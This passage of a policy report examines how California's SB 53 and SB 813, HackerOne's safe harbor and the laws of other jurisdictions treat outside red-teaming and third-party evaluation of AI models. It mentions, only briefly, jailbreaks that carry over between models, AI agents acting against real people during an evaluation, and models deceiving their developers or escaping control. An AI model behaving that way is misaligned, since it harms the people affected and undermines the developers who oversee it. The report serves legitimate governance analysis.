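Federal law limits the protection California can offer researchers. The state cannot amend the federal anti-hacking or copyright laws, or tell federal prosecutors whom to charge. It has more power over its own computer-crime law and over contracts. For example, California law governs OpenAI's Terms of Use, so the legislature could perhaps make any ban on good-faith testing in those terms unenforceable. It could also try to require developers to authorise such tests. That would help researchers under the federal anti-hacking law, where liability depends on whether they had permission. Developers might challenge either rule in court. The Working Group does not discuss these options.

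### Whether criminals would benefit

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not shield criminals who claim to be doing research, because it protects certain conduct rather than certain people. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection when a court reviews what they did. Klyman and colleagues add in their memo that foreign adversaries will find flaws in AI systems anyway, and that the public would not know about these flaws without outside testing.

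This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor, since a fraudster gains little from a promise that fails once somebody investigates. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because a suspension takes effect immediately, while a later review comes too late to withhold dangerous instructions that a model has already given.

Longpre and colleagues accept that the hard part of a safe harbor is telling researchers from criminals, so they suggest advance registration and approval by institutions. But these checks keep out some of the people the proposal is meant to help. Southen, whose suspension is the only one the paper describes, might have failed the requirement to belong to a recognised institution. The Working Group hopes to enlist thousands of testers, which conflicts with careful screening, and nobody has measured the tradeoff between the two.

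The memo also states that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", which can't be quite right. AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of the AI Security Institute's evaluations, and criminals can copy a published jailbreak. The 2024 paper is more careful. It expresses a belief that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, and says that the trade-off deserves more empirical study.

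### Telling the right people

Researchers who are free to test models still have to decide whom to tell about the flaws they find. Bommasani and colleagues call for rules of engagement that settle which models outsiders should assess and how much notice developers get before a flaw becomes public. In the informal discussions behind the 2024 paper, researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies and whether to publish the prompts that worked. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public awareness.

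Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it in early 2026, asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days in Longpre and colleagues' proposal, better protects researchers against a company that stalls. But while a software company can often write a patch in that time, some model flaws may have no direct fix, as OpenAI said of its own. After 90 days, the biologist with the virus instructions would be free to publish an attack that still works. She would probably do better to describe the danger and withhold the prompts, but the proposal has no special rule for this.

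Others besides the developer also need to know about a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily produces sexual images of children. The suppliers of its training data should check whether their collections contain real abuse images, and companies that built applications on the model should check whether their products do the same. Flaws also carry over between models. Researchers have shown that a jailbreak written for one language model can work on many others, so a report to a single developer would leave the other models exposed.

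The Working Group therefore wants a system for routing findings to everyone who may need to act, and suggests it could also carry accident reports. It does not say who would run the system. The operator would face difficult choices about whom to tell, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a warning about a shared flaw may give a developer's rivals a working attack on its model. The design in the 2024 paper doesn't address these choices, since researchers would report flaws through the same platform on which they registered with the developer.

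### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt, on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim.

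The framework covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which ordinary security safe harbors tend to leave out. It also partly addresses the problem of sole discretion, because under HackerOne's guidelines a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted best practice, but nobody is named to settle the dispute.

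A company can authorise tests only on systems it owns or controls, so a bank that builds a chatbot on another firm's model could authorise tests of the chatbot but not of the underlying model. Adopting the statement does not change which systems a company has opened to testing, so a developer could display the badge while excluding its best model. The announcement contains no specific commitment about account suspensions, and the framework has no system for passing findings to other affected companies.

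It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. It names General Motors, the UK Ministry of Defence and the United States Postal Service as examples of organisations with safe harbors for security research, but its launch announcement and guidelines don't name any adopters of the AI version. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

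## What California put into law

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after the Working Group published its report. Senator Scott Wiener's office had announced in July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was expanding the bill to carry out the report's recommendations. Legislators removed most of the bill's provisions on outside assessors before it passed.

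### Three versions of the bill

The 8 July version of the bill covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When it released a model, such a company would have had to publish the results of risk assessments by outside contractors, whom the Working Group would call second parties. The company would also have had to disclose how much time and access the assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could examine or tell the public. These requirements were close to what Bommasani and colleagues had asked for.

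The July text would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop a testing firm from reporting a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Individual contractors would have had the same protection from retaliation as employees, but neither protection would have covered disclosures to the press.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following its safety plan. The auditor would also have reported any part of the plan too vague to check. The committee argued that developers should not judge their own compliance, just as students do not grade their own exams. It accepted that few firms could do such audits yet, and chose 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

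These audits would have been narrower than the assessments the Working Group wanted, because the auditor would not have had to test any models. The public would have learned little, as the attorney general would have received only a high-level summary and published only anonymised, combined information.

The 5 September version dropped the audits, the protections for contractors and the detailed disclosures about assessors. It also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million, which the committee had added in July, to $500 million. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

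| Provision | 8 July | After July's committee amendments | 5 September and signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the developer uses third parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe how far outsiders can reproduce its risk assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclose assessors' access, independence and limits on what they may say | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | No | From 2030 | No |
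| Protect contracted assessors who warn the authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protect uninvited researchers | No | No | No |

### What the signed law requires

The signed law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing those risks.

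The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers therefore do not have to tell the public how outsiders tested a model for bias, for example.

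Neither duty requires a developer to use outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the second as a duty to disclose the involvement of evaluators "if any" (*California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

Suppose a developer pays a laboratory to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory gets four days with the public version, whose safeguards block most of the test questions, and the developer keeps the right to edit the findings. The July text would have required the developer to disclose the four days, the laboratory's lack of independence and the right to edit. Under the signed law, the developer could probably comply by stating only that an outside laboratory carried out part of its biological risk assessment, and a rival that hired nobody could state that no third-party evaluators took part.

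The law bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so the developer would risk violating it by calling the laboratory independent. The attorney general could also argue that one sentence does not convey the "extent" of the laboratory's involvement. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, but only the attorney general can sue.

A developer must also follow its own framework, which gives its promises some legal force. But this gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider outside expertise where appropriate", whereas it could break one to commission an outside assessment of every model. The July audits would have exposed commitments too vague to check, and the signed law has no substitute for them.

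### No safe harbor for researchers

SB 53 does not stop a developer from suing a researcher who tests its model in good faith or from suspending the researcher's account, and neither did any earlier version of the bill.

One clause works rather like a safe harbor for developers rather than researchers. California's Office of Emergency Services may decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets rules for reporting safety incidents that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules, and does so, counts as complying with California's incident reporting rules. The clause doesn't cover the law's other requirements, and a developer that makes the declaration but fails to follow the federal rules violates the state law too.

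The whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside researchers. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and update the employee who made the report monthly on any investigation. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

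Contractors lost their protection under SB 53 in September. According to the committee's analysis that month, this left third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" unprotected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review them. Most flaws that researchers find would not qualify as critical safety incidents. An incident generally has to involve actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The biologist in the earlier example probably could not report the virus instructions as an incident unless someone used them.

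The law also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give academics some of the computing power they lack. This provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Why legislators made the cuts

The committee said in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not match each cut to a complaint. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee also reprinted parts of the opponents' letters, which give some of the missing detail.

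In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked legislators to drop the separate report for each model. They wanted companies to rely on the documents they already publish, known as model cards, with "a high-level summary" of evaluations and of any third-party involvement. The signed law is very close to this, since it accepts a model card and requires only summaries.

The same groups objected to defining contractors as employees, which they said could cause confusion over workers' legal status. They suggested a "covered person" category that would include both. Legislators instead removed contractors altogether, which went further than the groups had asked in their letter.

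The reasons for dropping the audits are harder to trace. The trade groups' July letter addressed the bill as it stood before the committee added the audits, and their September letter addressed it after the audits had been removed. The committee had already raised the most obvious objection, a shortage of qualified auditors, in July and had delayed the audits until 2030 to address it.

Opponents also feared that detailed disclosures would help attackers and competitors. The trade groups compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras. That worry is reasonable for security plans, but it hardly applies to how many days an assessor had or who paid for the work. The July text also let developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. Removing the assessment disclosures seems the hardest cut to justify, because they would have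 required almost no effort or money from developers.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53 saw its light requirements as a strength. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee in July that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the list of supporters in September, argued that the bill would stop competition from pushing companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure instead of technical mandates.

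Anthropic's argument about competition is good. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that at least some developers had begun to disclose less, and a legal minimum can slow that. The claim about verification is weaker. The Working Group wanted outsiders to verify claims, and a disclosure law mostly produces more claims to check.

Critics concentrate on this gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), but says it has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group adds that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. If it later regretted a stricter commitment, it could publish a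 new policy. (The law requires a justification for any material change, but sets no standard for a good one.)

Removing the contractor protections strengthens this criticism. If enforcement relies on tips, the law should protect the people most likely to have them, and a hired tester may be the first outsider to see that a published summary is misleading. Under the signed law, the tester's contract can still forbid reporting this to the attorney general, unless another law overrides it.

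GovAI's review *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment first published in November 2026, is more favourable. Its authors include Singer and Cuéllar, who worked on the California report. They write that SB 53 generates evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify what companies say.

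Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and the attorney general can sue. But the law gives neither of them a right to test a model or inspect the records behind a published summary. State officials can usefully compare what a company tells them with what it tells the public, but both accounts come from the company.

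### Outside evaluation since the law took effect

Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish the required summary with each new frontier model. But the developer and the tester still largely decide how much to reveal about an outside test. For example, SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to say whether the tester switched off the model's safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's models.

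The law also does not explicitly require developers to disclose the support they give an evaluator, which can be substantial. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, provided free by OpenAI. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

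This shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee and that few independent groups could afford such an investigation alone, but it does not mean that METR's findings were biased.

### Voluntary audits under SB 813

California returned to the subject with SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It began as a very different proposal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the spring 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified systems.

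CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators then weakened the reward by replacing immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. A later version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI safety, but the final law includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

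SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The agency must consider an applicant's technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors. Approved auditors must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

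Under the law, developers do not have to undergo an audit to build or release a system in California. A developer that undergoes one anyway gets a modest benefit, because a court hearing a claim over harm from its system must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. This is a small version of the legal advantage that the Working Group thought outside checks would bring.

The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law codifies "one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel, but it does so only in part. An approved auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. Bommasani and colleagues would call such an auditor a second party. The law also gives auditors no right to access models and doesn't protect uninvited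 researchers.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Together the two laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but they do little to create demand for audits. A requirement cut from SB 53 would have created that demand by making large developers buy an audit every year. New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that companies with something to hide have little reason to volunteer for one.

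Some legislators want to go further with the proposed Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 2026).

### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act looked stricter at first. In July 2025 the California committee described independent audits as arguably the most significant difference between that bill and SB 53. The comparison in its September analysis did not mention audits, although SB 53 no longer included them by then. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and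 Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law appears to let developers decide whether to use outside assessors, and to offer no protection to uninvited researchers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed and when an early search finds no suitable evaluator.

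Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This promise resembles the legal and technical safe harbors Longpre and colleagues proposed. However, it covers evaluators the developer has accepted, so a researcher who starts testing uninvited gains little from it.

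The US federal government has concentrated on its own access to models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper no developer has to submit to outside assessment, but an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government's conduct since the order amounts to licensing in practice. The framework does not address access for uninvited researchers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.
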